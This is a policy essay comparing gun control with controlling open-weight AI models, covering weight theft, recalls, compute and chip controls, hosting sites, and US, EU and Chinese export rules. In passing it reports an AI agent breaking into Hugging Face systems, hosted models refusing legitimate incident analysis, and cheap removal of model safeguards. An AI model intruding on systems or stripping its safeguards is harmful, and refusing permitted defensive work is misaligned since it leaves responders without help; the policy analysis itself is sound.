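The Swiss Army tells soldiers in its leaflet *Les bons réflexes contre les pertes d’armes* never to leave a gun unattended in public and to check after each period of service that they are taking home their own. The army still recorded 70 missing guns in 2020, 98 in 2021, 96 in 2022 and 101 in 2023, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss army lost 101 firearms in 2023* (2024). Thieves took 95 of the 101. Swissinfo's *Almost 5,000 army guns go AWOL* reports that losses were especially high between 1995 and 2004, when the army discharged more soldiers than usual. An army can evidently lose track of some guns during a reform that reduces the number kept in homes.

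Soldiers must report a stolen gun at once, but they often discover the theft only when they pack for the next exercise or leave the army. About 5,100 guns went missing between 1969 and 2015, and around 6 percent were recovered, according to Swissinfo. The army got back 32 in 2023, mostly from the homes of people who had reported them missing or from later tenants of those homes.

Theft is harder for a developer to detect than for a soldier who keeps a rifle in a cupboard, because copying a file leaves the original in place. Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, began uploading confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centres to a personal account in May 2022. Google did not notice until December 2023, seven months after the last of these uploads. An American jury convicted him in January 2026.

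A developer also can't tolerate anything like the Swiss rate of loss. About 170,000 Swiss army guns are in circulation, and 101 are lost each year, which is roughly one in 1,700, or one every three or four days. Switzerland remains a safe country despite these losses, but a developer could lose control of a model through a single theft.

Reporting a theft quickly is still worthwhile. If a company reports that someone has stolen a model with strong hacking abilities, hospitals and banks can hurry to fix their systems, and other developers can check whether the same thief has broken into theirs. The thief may keep the model secret, so the report could be the only warning they get. However, a developer has a reason to stay quiet, since the news would embarrass it and could lower its share price.

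Present rules only partly deal with this. The European code of practice gives developers that sign it five days to report a serious security breach, including theft of weights. SB 53 requires a report of stolen weights only if the theft leads to death or injury, which is too late to warn the first victims. A rule closer to the Swiss one would require developers to report confidentially to the government as soon as they had good reason to suspect a theft.

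### Registering copies and models

A developer can keep something like a gun register for unreleased weights, listing every copy, the machine that holds it and the people who have opened it. The register helps detect theft, and a government inspector could check it.

After publication, such a register would be out of date almost immediately, since anyone can make more identical copies without telling anybody.

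Governments can register models instead. Under the European Union's AI Act, developers must notify the European Commission when a model crosses a threshold of training compute, whether or not they plan to publish the weights. Officials then know that the model exists and whom to contact about it, but not who is using it.

A voluntary list of users could still do some good. Car makers keep owners' addresses to warn them about faulty brakes. Developers could likewise invite hospitals and companies to sign up for safety notices about the models they use. Attackers wouldn't join, but the notices would be for users who need to know about hidden faults.

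### Recalling a released model

Recalling published weights fails for the same reason as buying them back, because returning or deleting one copy leaves all the others.

After the weights of Meta's first LLaMA model leaked in March 2023, the company sent takedown requests to sites that hosted the files or helped people download them. But the weights were also spreading through BitTorrent, which lets users send pieces of a file directly to one another, so there was no central copy to delete. About a week after the leak, a programmer published software that could run the smaller versions on a laptop. That July, Meta released the model's successor, Llama 2, for anyone to download.

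Mistral, a French developer, made little effort to recall a model that leaked in January 2024. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said an over-enthusiastic employee of an early customer had leaked an older model. He suggested only that the uploader might credit the company, in a comment on the page where the file had appeared.

Developers have also tried to withdraw models they published on purpose. In April 2024, a team at Microsoft released WizardLM-2 and took it down within about a day, explaining that the team had missed a required test for toxic output. Users who had already saved the files put them back on Hugging Face. That August, the video company Runway deleted its page for Stable Diffusion 1.5, a popular image model, without explanation. Other users soon posted the same weights on a new page.

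In late 2025, Google removed its open model Gemma from AI Studio, a website where people could try it, after a US senator complained that it had invented a sexual misconduct allegation against her. This stopped casual visitors from asking Gemma factual questions there, a use Google said it had never intended, but people who had the weights could still use the model.

None of these models was known to pose the dangers that governments now fear, so hosts and users had little reason to cooperate. They might try harder to remove a model that could help make a pathogen. But the people most likely to keep such a model would be those who wanted to make a pathogen, and a recall would publicize the model's usefulness.

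The European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. A developer that hosts its model can comply by switching it off. If the model was openly released, the developer can delete its own page for the model and stop offering it through its own service, but it can only ask users to delete their copies.

That request can still help. If researchers found a back door in an open model, most hospitals and companies would want to stop using it, and they could switch to a fixed version. Software companies already rely on this kind of cooperation when they publish security updates. Recall therefore works fairly well for open models when a fault endangers the model's own users, but very badly when users endanger other people.

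### Amnesties

A gun amnesty lets people hand in weapons without punishment. In the Swiss canton of Solothurn, people handed in an average of 579 guns a year between 2010 and 2025, or nearly 9,300 in total, along with several tonnes of ammunition, according to Allemann (2026), in *Freiwillige Waffenabgabe 2010*. Few of these guns were probably about to be used in a crime, but an unwanted pistol that has been handed in can no longer reach a burglar, a curious child or a relative in despair.

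An amnesty for published weights would not have this benefit, because a burglar or relative could download the model even if the owner had surrendered a copy. It would also be unclear what the amnesty forgave, since downloading an open model is normally legal.

A return rule makes a little more sense for weights that somebody has stolen but not yet posted. An employee who has taken a copy home might confess if the law offered leniency for reporting it quickly. The developer couldn't be sure that the employee had deleted every copy, but it would learn how the theft happened and could look for the file before it spread. The offer would have to expire once the weights were public.

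## What can still be controlled after release: ammunition, chips, hosts and borders

An amnesty can't reduce the supply of a file that anyone can download again. But model weights do nothing until a computer runs them, and most people get them from a hosting website. Similarly, every gun needs cartridges, and almost every gun passes through a factory and a shop. Where a few companies handle something that many users need, a government has a control point that it may be able to use even when the tool itself is widespread.

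### Cartridges in Swiss homes

Swiss soldiers used to keep a sealed tin of 50 rifle cartridges at home so they could fight on the way to their units if war broke out. In 2007 Switzerland stopped issuing the tins, and the army began to collect them. By March 2011 it had recovered more than 99 percent of them. The army knew who had a tin and saw most of those soldiers again at their next period of service.

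Ammunition remained easy to buy. Anyone who may buy a particular type of gun may also buy cartridges for it. The buyer shows identification, and a seller with doubts can ask for a criminal-record extract or a recent acquisition permit. The Weapons Act sets no limit on quantity, though Zurich requires approval from the fire police to store more than 300 kilograms. The rules are looser at a shooting range, where even someone under 18 can buy cartridges to fire immediately under supervision. The change in 2007 therefore limited soldiers' immediate access to ammunition in a crisis more than it limited supply, because they no longer had cartridges at home unless they had bought some.

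In December 2025, the Swiss Senate rejected a motion for the army to issue ammunition for home storage again, by 31 votes to 9 with 3 abstentions. Werner Salzmann, a senator from the right-wing Swiss People's Party, had proposed the motion, and a Senate committee had recommended home storage. According to Swissinfo's *Swiss Senate rejects soldiers taking home ammunition*, Salzmann argued that circumstances had changed greatly since 2007 and that soldiers with ammunition would be safer during a mobilisation. He expected no extra suicides or murders, because the army now examines recruits psychologically. Opponents replied that the army would have time to hand out ammunition in an emergency, and that suicides and crimes with army guns had fallen since it stopped issuing ammunition for home storage. One opponent warned that accepting the motion would mean accepting "even more femicides and suicides",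 according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland Today*.

The opponents' evidence is weaker than they implied. Gun suicides were already falling before 2007. The best Swiss study examined the army reform of 2003, and its data stop at the end of 2008, so it provides little evidence about ammunition. But Salzmann probably expected too much of the psychological examination, since people who kill themselves with army weapons are less likely than others to have an earlier attempt on record.

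Japan controls ammunition more strictly. Its few gun owners need permission to buy cartridges and must record how many they buy and fire, so the police can notice if some are missing.

### The computers that run open models

Computing power is the closest counterpart to ammunition, because a model can't run without it. Kimi K3.1 Pro takes up three terabytes, and Nvidia's H200, an AI chip released in 2024, has 141 gigabytes of memory, so holding the model takes 22 chips. In practice that means three eight-chip servers, which together cost roughly a million dollars. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, estimates that running a leading model at full capacity can take hardware worth millions of dollars.

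Few criminals would buy such servers, but they could rent them. At three dollars per chip per hour, the 24 chips would cost about $3,500 for a weekend. A ransomware gang could afford that easily, and so could many individuals.

Small models need much less memory. Storing each weight in half a byte lowers quality somewhat but shrinks a model with 27 billion weights to about 14 gigabytes, which fits on a gaming graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory. Gomes notes that free programs such as Ollama and LM Studio let people run compressed models on consumer hardware, where no cloud company can monitor them.

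A rule on computing power could therefore affect people who rent servers for the largest models, but hardly anyone with a small model. It would work only if cloud companies knew who their customers were. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report those who trained large models with potential for malicious use. The Biden administration left office without finalizing that proposal. American companies still have to refuse customers under US sanctions. Guidance from May 2025 also warns that they may need government approval if they know a customer based in China is training a model for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction.

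These checks focus on foreigners and on training, so they would probably miss an American who rents three servers for a weekend to run a model that somebody else trained. A cloud company could look for the files of known dangerous models, but customers can encrypt or alter the files, and most people who run open models have good reasons to. Hospitals and banks would also object to the company searching their data.

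Models are also getting cheaper to run. Gomes cites Stanford University's AI Index, which found that the cost of running a system as good as GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, fell by a factor of more than 280 between November 2022 and October 2024. Hardware costs fell by only about 30 percent a year, so most of the saving must have come from smaller and more efficient models. To keep preventing the same misuse, a government would have to regulate cheaper and cheaper machines, eventually including ordinary gaming computers.

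Chips also differ from cartridges because running a model doesn't use them up. A gun owner who can't buy more cartridges eventually has a useless gun, but someone who can't buy more chips can keep using the old ones for years and download better models to run on them. Rented computing is closer to ammunition, since the customer uses up the hours and has to pay for more. A cloud company that checked its customers would resemble a shooting range, where people fire their cartridges on site under supervision.

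Computing power may still limit the scale of misuse. One person can run one copy of a small model on a desktop, but running thousands of copies to probe different networks at once requires a large data centre. Few companies can supply one, and they would notice the order.

### Controls on the chips themselves

The supply of advanced chips is unusually concentrated. Nvidia designs most of them and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them. Gomes cites figures showing that the United States has about three-quarters of the computing performance of the world's large AI clusters and China about 15 percent. Only 30 countries had public cloud centres that offered AI chips.

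The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, mainly to slow the training of new models. The controls have changed with politics, and in December 2025 President Trump said Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. Smugglers have also evaded them. The Justice Department broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025, using false shipping papers to hide their destination. Smuggling chips is still harder than copying weights, because somebody has to buy, pack and ship the chips.

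Gomes would build the controls into the chips. A chip could produce a cryptographic certificate of what it was running, and it could limit large jobs that lacked one. Governments could then let weights circulate widely and still have some oversight of how people run them. Gomes admits that existing chips and civil liberties make this difficult. Old chips would take years to wear out, and New York's rule for 3D printers has the same weakness because it affects only future sales. A government that could check what every large computer was doing might also use that power against journalists or political opponents.

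### Marking guns and watching dealers

Gun makers have to mark each gun with a serial number. If American police find a gun at a crime scene, they can ask the federal firearms agency, ATF, to trace it. ATF asks the maker which wholesaler received the gun, asks the wholesaler which shop bought it, and asks the shop who the first buyer was. Shops must keep these records, and they send them to ATF when they close. Congress has forbidden a central register of owners, so the trace usually ends with the first buyer, even if the gun has changed hands several times since.

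Traces also help inspectors decide which dealers to visit. ATF reported in 2000 that 1.2 percent of dealers had sold 57 percent of the guns it traced to active dealers in 1998. Some of these dealers were just large shops, but others were selling carelessly or illegally. A government with few inspectors can do more by checking a thousand shops than by watching millions of owners.

Dealers need a federal licence, so ATF can shut down a dealer that breaks the rules. Lawsuits put much less pressure on the industry. More than 30 American cities and counties sued gun makers around 2000 over the cost of gun violence, and in 2005 Congress passed the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act to stop such cases. It blocks most suits against makers and dealers over crimes that other people commit with guns they made or sold. Victims can still sue over a defective gun, over a dealer who sold to someone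 obviously dangerous, or over a company that knowingly broke a law on sales or marketing. Families of people killed at Sandy Hook Elementary School used the marketing exception against the gun maker Remington, whose insurers paid $73 million in 2022.

The act gives honest makers some certainty, since they can't control what a stranger does with a rifle ten years later. But it also means a maker risks little by continuing to supply a shop whose guns keep turning up in crimes.

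### What developers owe

AI developers have no equivalent immunity in the United States. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed a mother's lawsuit against Character.AI over her son's suicide to proceed, and treated the chatbot app as a product for some of her claims. The company ran the chatbot itself, and no outsider had altered it.

A hospital attacked with an open model would have a much harder case. The hospital would have to find out which model the attacker used and show that the developer should have foreseen the attack. The developer would answer that a criminal had removed the safeguards and that similar models were available elsewhere. A fingerprint in the model's output might identify the model but not the attacker, because every downloader has the same file. Even if the hospital won, a small developer might be unable to pay the damages, and a foreign one might ignore the judgment.

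The European Union's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product from 9 December 2026. People can claim compensation for injury, property damage or lost data caused by a defective product without proving that the maker was careless. The directive excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, so a hobbyist who publishes a model would often be exempt, but a company that sells services around a free model might not be. It's unclear whether a model is defective merely because a criminal found it useful.

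Gomes expects the directive to put more pressure on companies that use modified models. But under the EU's AI rules, someone who modifies a model takes on a developer's duties only if the change is substantial, and the European Commission's guidelines judge that mainly by the computing power used. Removing a model's safeguards takes a few dozen training examples and a few minutes, so it falls far below the threshold. A rule based on how dangerous the change is would make more sense, though enforcing it against someone at home would be about as hard as finding a homemade gun.

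### Hosts as dealers

Hugging Face and similar sites resemble gun shops in that many people get their models there, but the sites have far fewer duties. Hugging Face doesn't need a licence, doesn't have to check who is downloading, and can usually publish whatever a developer uploads.

US law protects websites from most liability for what their users post, though courts have said little about whether this covers model weights. In Europe, the Digital Services Act requires hosts to let people report illegal material, and a host can lose its protection from liability if it knows about such material and leaves it up. These rules help little with open models, because most are legal, and legislators would first have to define which are not. In 2025 the British government tried this for one narrow class, with a bill to make it a crime to create, possess or distribute AI tools designed to produce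 images of child sexual abuse. Such tools are easier to define than models that are too good at hacking, because the tools have no legitimate use.

When one host bans a model, users can move it to another, as they did after a ban by the image-model site Civitai. Users had uploaded thousands of small add-on models to the site that let an image generator draw a particular actress, streamer or private person, and many people used them to make fake pornography. In May 2025 Civitai banned models of real people under pressure from its card payment processors. By July the news site 404 Media had found more than 5,000 of the removed models on Hugging Face, where users had re-uploaded them. The add-on models were small enough for volunteers to save and move in bulk.

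The ban still did some good. A casual visitor to Civitai could no longer find a model of a classmate next to models of landscapes and cartoons, and new models of real people lost their biggest audience. But the ban didn't take the old files out of circulation. It would have worked better if the main hosts had shared a list of removed files and blocked exact copies, as many platforms already do with known images of child abuse. Users could get around this by changing a file slightly, so the hosts would also need people to review uploads.

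The case also suggests that payment companies are a stronger control point than hosts. Civitai could ignore critics for years, but it couldn't easily do without card payments. This power also calls for caution, because a payment company can cut off a lawful business without a hearing, as American gun dealers have long complained. A public rule with a right of appeal would be fairer than leaving the decision to payment companies.

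Volunteers couldn't move the largest models as easily, so an American order to Hugging Face would make Kimi K3.1 Pro harder to get. But anyone with a fast connection could still download it from ModelScope, a site that the Chinese company Alibaba runs.

### The Swiss vote of 2019 and the guns in Mexico

Foreign suppliers are a familiar problem in gun law, and Europe has had some success in dealing with them. After the 2015 Paris attacks, the European Union tightened its firearms directive, especially for semi-automatic guns with large magazines. Switzerland isn't in the EU, but it belongs to the Schengen area, whose members have abolished routine passport checks at their shared borders and exchange police information. Schengen members have to adopt new rules of this kind, and Switzerland could have lost its place if it refused.

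Swiss shooting groups collected enough signatures to force a referendum, arguing that the rules would burden honest shooters and do nothing about terrorists, who don't buy their guns legally. The government answered that the changes were small and that leaving Schengen would hurt policing, tourism and trade. In May 2019, 63.7 percent of voters and every canton except Ticino accepted the new rules. Switzerland had negotiated an exception that lets soldiers keep their army rifles after service. The Czech Republic, which had no such exception, challenged the directive in the EU's highest court and lost.

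Switzerland adopted the EU's firearm rules because it wanted something that the EU could withhold. The rules were also easy to comply with, since most of the target shooters who must show that they still shoot would have kept shooting anyway. The Swiss might have refused if the EU had demanded that they give up their rifles.

Mexico has much less influence over its neighbour. Mexico's own gun laws are strict, and the army runs the country's few legal gun shops. Yet 70 percent of the guns that Mexican authorities recovered and submitted for tracing between 2014 and 2018 came from the United States, according to the US Government Accountability Office. The share among all recovered guns may be lower, because Mexico doesn't submit every gun and may favour those that look American. Even so, smugglers evidently bring in many guns bought legally in American shops.

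Mexico sued American gun makers, alleging that they helped dealers supply smugglers. In 2025 the US Supreme Court unanimously rejected the case under the 2005 immunity act because Mexico hadn't plausibly alleged that the makers had helped dealers break the law.

Most of the leading open models come from China, so the United States is closer to Mexico's position than to the EU's. Models are also harder to stop at the border than guns entering Mexico, because they arrive by download rather than in cars that customs officers can search.

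### European and American rules

The European Union is trying to repeat its success with guns. Its AI Act applies to general-purpose models that developers make available in the EU, wherever the developers are based. The act presumes that a model poses systemic risks if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must then test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. Developers of free open models are exempt from some of the act's paperwork, but not from these duties. The European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models since August 2026.

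A Chinese company has a reason to comply if it sells hosted access or cloud services in Europe, but little reason if it only posts weights on a Chinese website. A small but capable model may fall below the threshold altogether. Developers can also exclude European users, as Meta did when its terms for Llama 4 and some earlier image-reading models denied usage rights to people and companies based in the EU. European businesses had to take those terms seriously, but a criminal in Europe could have ignored them.

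American export controls on AI mostly cover chips. In January 2025 the Biden administration announced controls on the weights of very large models, but according to Just Security these applied only to closed models. The Trump administration dropped them that May. Export rules also generally don't cover published technology, so a developer that posts its weights for everyone puts them largely outside these rules.

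The US government tried a different method in June 2026. It told Anthropic that it needed official permission to give any foreigner, even one living in the United States, access to its hosted models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, and the public had no access to Fable for 20 days. Lawfare calls the requirement the first American export control on an AI model itself. The day after the shutdown, Zhipu, which uses the name Z.ai abroad, released the weights of GLM-5.2 and advertised it as a model that any company could run on its own hardware, regardless of borders.

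*Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold* (2026) takes the reversal as a sign that such restrictions are hard to sustain when similar abilities are available elsewhere. That is plausible, but Anthropic had agreed to extra safeguards before the government lifted the order, so officials may have got much of what they wanted. The episode does show that a government has much more power over a hosted model than over an open one.

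In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that export controls can reduce the risks of open models only "at the right chokepoints". For a Chinese model, the useful American control points are chips, cloud companies and access to American customers. All of these are indirect, because they can make the next model more expensive to train or harder to sell but don't affect people who already have the released one.

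Tech Policy Press reports that some American officials suggested restrictions on Chinese open models in retaliation for alleged distillation, or training a model on a rival's answers. An article in Just Security argues that export controls on open models would be porous and would reduce American influence. It recommends judging each model's risks and choosing a suitable form of release, instead of trying to stop particular people from getting public information. This is sensible for models that haven't been released yet, but somebody in the developer's own country has to judge those made abroad.

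### China's draft export controls

China began to do some of this on 16 October 2026, when two ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to its list of banned and restricted exports. Companies had to register certain transfers from that day, while the public could comment on the draft until 15 November. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that foreigners could still use restricted models through websites, apps and programming interfaces. The controls would also not cover technology that was already public.

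The draft's thresholds are more than 10²⁶ training operations, more than two trillion weights, or abilities among the world's ten best, according to *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026), which takes them from an account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV. Models trained on what China calls "important data" would face restrictions whatever their size, and those trained on "core data" couldn't leave the country.

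Several open models already exceed the threshold. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, according to Govrin's *Who Seeds the Intelligence, Seeds the Rules*, and Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot published after the draft came out, is larger. So far the threshold evidently triggers paperwork rather than a ban. The CCTV-linked account says open releases will get almost automatic approval, so a company can export as soon as it reports, according to 华尔街见闻's *谭谈：“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事*. The account adds that DeepSeek and MiniMax have already completed their registration and may release models openly.

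This resembles a shall-issue gun permit. The developer files a form and the government approves it, but the government now learns of releases in advance and has an office that could refuse them. The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) likewise concludes that Beijing is letting open models out while making clear that it can stop them.

The draft rules on hacking could prove stricter. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reports that China would ban exports of AI technology for writing or altering malicious code, and restrict technology for finding flaws in software. A good general-purpose model can do both, so the ban could cover such models unless officials apply it only to specialised tools. Zhipu's GLM-5.3 shows why officials might want to include them. In a test by Anthropic, it fully exploited a software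 flaw in 50 of 410 attempts, against 56 for Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had restricted because of its hacking ability. The draft can't keep GLM-5.3 itself from spreading abroad, because its weights were already public.

Zhipu first offered GLM-5.3 on 14 August and published the weights two weeks later. Moonshot waited 11 days with Kimi K3, according to *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026). During such a gap, the developer still controls the model, outsiders can test the hosted version, and software companies can start fixing the flaws it finds. The gap is probably the best time to control an open model. American and British testers can use it to warn people, but only the Chinese government can be sure of stopping the release.

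### Whether Beijing will use its power

Webster, writing two months before the draft, thought Beijing hadn't decided how to balance openness against control. Officials had allowed the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, so they apparently didn't consider the risks unacceptable. Open models also benefit China because they spread Chinese technology, undercut expensive American models and may bring customers to Chinese cloud companies. They help developers cope with the chip shortage too, since users can run the models on their own machines instead of the developer's.

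Webster doubts that fear of dissidents would change this, because the Chinese government already monitors its citizens' internet use. A cyberattack on Chinese interests seems a more likely trigger. China has many old computers and poorly protected networks, and people can use an open model to attack them as easily as American ones. AsiaOne reports that the United States and China set up a dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents with advanced AI in September 2026. These make it easier to show Beijing evidence that a model is dangerous to both countries, though neither gives Washington a veto over Chinese releases.

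Chinese limits would matter most to countries that can't train leading models themselves. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* describes an index of 139 government-backed AI projects outside the United States and China. Forty of the language-model projects disclose their method, and 23 of those use an existing open model for at least part of the work. CNAS, a Washington think tank, wrote in October 2026 that the draft was a sign that Beijing's support for open models might be changing, and discussed what this would mean for such countries.

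If Beijing stopped new releases of Qwen, a ministry that had already downloaded the model could keep running it, but within a year or two it would be outdated. Sharma thinks China gives the weights away to sell the services around them and to profit from the dependency, as Huawei did with telecoms equipment. The dependency is weaker with open weights, because another company can run and repair the same model. It is strongest where a government relies on a Chinese cloud company to run the model, since Beijing could order that company to stop.

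## Who gains from wide access, and how much harm one failure can do

If the Chinese government stopped open releases, hospitals, security teams and criminals would all lose access to new models. Whether the world became safer would depend on who had been making better use of them. Research in the United States mostly counts against the similar claim, long made by gun-rights advocates, that wide access to guns favours defenders. They argue that an armed citizen can stop a criminal, and that criminals who expect armed citizens may not attempt a crime.

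### Counting defensive gun uses

Estimates of how often American civilians use guns in self-defence run from about 116,000 to 2.5 million times a year. The National Research Council's *Firearms and Violence* (2005) explains how two surveys from the early 1990s produced such different numbers. The lower figure comes from a government survey of nearly 100,000 people, whose interviewers asked about self-defence only if the person reported being the victim of certain crimes. They would have missed someone who scared off a prowler before anything happened. The higher figure comes from a private telephone survey of about 5,000 adults, whose interviewers asked everyone about using a gun for protection. About 95 percent of eligible households took part in the government survey, while the response rate for the telephone survey was somewhere between 14 and 61 percent.

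When researchers asked the same 3,006 people both sets of questions, the government's questions produced a third as many reports. The wording therefore explains only part of the 22-fold gap.

False answers may explain much of the rest. Suppose ten people in a sample of 1,000 have used a gun in self-defence. Only those ten can wrongly deny it, but any of the other 990 can wrongly claim it. If 2 percent of the 990 do, the survey counts about 20 false cases, twice the true number, even if all ten real users stay silent. *Defensive Gun Uses*, which analyses another telephone survey, makes the same point about rare events. However, some people may hide a gun use that was illegal, and the National Research Council found no factual basis for saying whether false claims outnumber concealed cases.

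RAND's researchers consider the 2.5 million figure "not plausible" and the government's figure probably too low, according to The Trace (2022). For *Lifetime and Past-Year Defensive Gun Use*, Anestis, Burke and colleagues (2025) surveyed 3,000 American adults with access to a gun. Of these adults, 91.7 percent had never used a gun defensively, while 18.5 percent had at some point faced a threat from someone else's gun. Less than 1 percent had shown a gun to a threatening person in the past year. That amounts to several hundred thousand people nationally, but the estimate rests on 20 answers, each representing roughly 33,000 Americans.

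Even a perfect count wouldn't show how many crimes guns deter, because a crime that never starts can't be counted. Comparing crime before and after a change in carry laws is a better test.

### What happened when more people carried guns

Many American states adopted shall-issue laws for carrying concealed guns in the belief that armed citizens would deter criminals. They also adopted stand-your-ground laws, which let people use deadly force in public without first trying to retreat. RAND concluded in 2023 that the evidence suggests both kinds of law instead increase gun violence, and it gave that evidence its highest grade. According to Napoletano, in its final edition RAND gives that grade to the evidence linking shall-issue laws to higher rates of total homicide, gun homicide and violent crime.

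Parker's *Guns in Public* describes a July 2026 study of 11 states that stopped requiring a carry permit between 2015 and 2019. In the year after the change, violent crime was about 7 percent higher and gun assaults about 12 percent higher than they would otherwise have been. Assaults with other weapons didn't change significantly, which makes a general rise in violence a less likely explanation. Burglary and theft didn't fall, though one might expect them to if criminals had become more afraid of armed citizens.

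Gun assaults began to rise after legislators passed the laws but before the laws took effect. Parker thinks gun owners had already started carrying more often, though the early rise could also have had another cause. Most of the 11 states are less urban than the country as a whole, and earlier studies of permitless carry found mixed effects or none.

Switzerland offers little support for the idea that armed citizens deter crime, although it has many guns and few gun homicides. Very few people there are allowed to carry a gun in public, so a robber can be fairly sure that a stranger in the street is unarmed. The Czech Republic would be a better example for supporters of carrying, because most licence holders there can legally carry a concealed handgun and gun homicides are still rare. But a low rate in one country can't show that carrying is the reason for it.

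### Attack and defence with open models

Defenders could gain more from AI than from guns, because a software fix can protect everyone who installs it, whereas a gun protects the people near it. This is the strongest reason to take seriously the argument by Microsoft and its co-signers that defenders need models comparable to the attackers'.

An incident at Hugging Face supports the view that wide access helps defenders. In July 2026, an AI agent broke into parts of the company's systems, and staff used other AI agents to analyze more than 17,000 recorded actions by the intruder. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) reports that the hosted models staff tried first refused to help because the records contained real attack commands. Staff finished the analysis with the open model GLM-5.2 on their own machines, which also kept the records inside the company. The intruder was mainly an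 unreleased model that OpenAI had been testing with weakened safeguards.

In this case a closed model did the damage and an open one helped with the response. But nobody compared the two kinds of model under equal conditions, and hosted providers could solve the problem by giving identified emergency teams a version that refuses less.

Open models help attackers too. British and American testers found that Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from helping with attacks, according to the technology site The Decoder. Repeated attempts are also cheap. Commey reports AISI's estimates that one long attempt on a simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. For the price of one attempt with Claude Opus, an attacker could make about 70 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though the cheaper attempts may fail more often. AISI also warns that the shrinking gap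 between closed and open models leaves defenders less time to prepare, The Decoder reports.

Attackers need only one method that works, while defenders have to check a repair, distribute it and persuade people to install it. In July, the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearing house to pass flaws found with AI to the organisations that can fix them. The announcement didn't include figures on how quickly flaws were being fixed, which would be better evidence of the balance between attackers and defenders than another hacking test.

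Drones in Ukraine show how the balance between attackers and defenders can shift. Cheap drones at first helped a smaller army hold off a larger one. Then both sides adopted them, and defenders had to buy expensive protection against cheap attacks. Defenders who gain an early advantage from open models could lose it in the same way.

Biology looks worse for defenders. In his reply for Anthropic, Amodei argues that defences are slow, citing Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to speed up Covid vaccines. The first vaccines won approval within a year, but much of the world waited far longer for doses. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* finds that models outperform PhD-level experts at writing laboratory protocols and troubleshooting experiments. A would-be attacker still needs materials, equipment and practical skill, so good advice may not be enough.

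The industry letter's argument about defenders covers only cybersecurity. Its signers could be right about hacking and Amodei could be right about biological viruses. If so, it would be a mistake to apply the same release rule to every ability.

### A model of who is delayed

Commey tries to turn the dispute into a calculation. A laboratory has a finished model that people could use for attack or defence, and an imaginary planner chooses the release policy that is best for society. The planner can offer the model only as a hosted service, give selected defenders early access before publishing the weights, publish the weights immediately with safeguards, or publish them with almost none.

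If access to a model is restricted, sophisticated attackers, such as state agencies and organised gangs, can steal a similar model, train one on a hosted model's answers or use a foreign release. Opportunistic attackers lack these options and act mainly when a model is easy to get. Defenders work in many organisations, some of which have little money or time to look for a substitute.

Commey assumes that while the laboratory withholds its model, sophisticated attackers and defenders find substitutes at constant average rates, independently of each other. A substitute is either good enough or no use at all, and the laboratory keeps to the policy it announces. Sophisticated attackers can remove an open model's safeguards, but the safeguards still deter some opportunists. The planner then compares policies with this equation:

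W = ∫ e^(−ρt) [b(t) − H(t)] dt − I

W is the welfare a policy produces. At each time t, b is the benefit people get from things like privacy, competition and local control, and H is the expected harm. H rises as attackers' abilities outgrow defenders', and also includes opportunistic misuse. The integral adds up benefit minus harm from now on, and e^(−ρt) gives later years less weight. I is a one-time deduction for lasting losses, such as those caused by the inability to recall published weights.

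The main result is that withholding a model gives sophisticated attackers an advantage if they find substitutes faster than defenders do. Commey's illustrative starting rates for finding substitutes are 0.95 a year for these attackers and 0.70 for defenders. A group with rate λ has a 1 − e^(−λt) chance of having a substitute after t years. The table shows the chances after one year, assuming that opportunists find almost no substitutes.

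| Group | Chance of having a substitute if the laboratory withholds the model | Increase if it publishes immediately |
|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated attackers | 61% | 39 percentage points |
| Defenders | 50% | 50 percentage points |
| Opportunistic attackers | close to 0% | almost 100 percentage points |

If the model is equally useful to everyone, publishing it helps defenders more than sophisticated attackers. But opportunists gain the most, so whether the laboratory should publish depends on how many opportunists there are and how much harm they can do.

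Sophisticated attackers can also gain more from publication than defenders if they are slower to find substitutes for the model. If defenders find substitutes at a rate of 1.5 a year and attackers at 0.2, publication adds 3.7 times as much to the attackers' abilities as to the defenders'. Attackers can also gain more when the model is much more useful for attack than for defence, as Amodei fears is the case in biology.

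All else equal, the case for publication gets stronger as sophisticated attackers find substitutes faster. Publication may become the better choice above some rate. But if opportunistic misuse or irreversible losses are bad enough, withholding is better no matter how fast those attackers find substitutes.

With Commey's starting values, the best policy is to give selected defenders a head start of 1.72 years and then publish. Immediate release with safeguards is a close second. Commey also tried 2,048 other combinations of values. Release with safeguards was best in 43.6 percent of them, a head start in 31.3 percent, permanent control in 18.3 percent and release with minimal safeguards in 6.8 percent. These percentages aren't probabilities, because Commey chose the ranges of values to test. With wider ranges, release with safeguards is best only slightly more often than permanent control,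 at 33.4 percent versus 32.3 percent.

A head start helps defenders only if they finish their repairs before attackers find a substitute and before the weights are released. At Commey's starting rates, defenders take almost five months on average to put protection in place, so they would have had only about a 7 percent chance of doing so in the 11 days between Kimi K3's hosted launch and the release of its weights.

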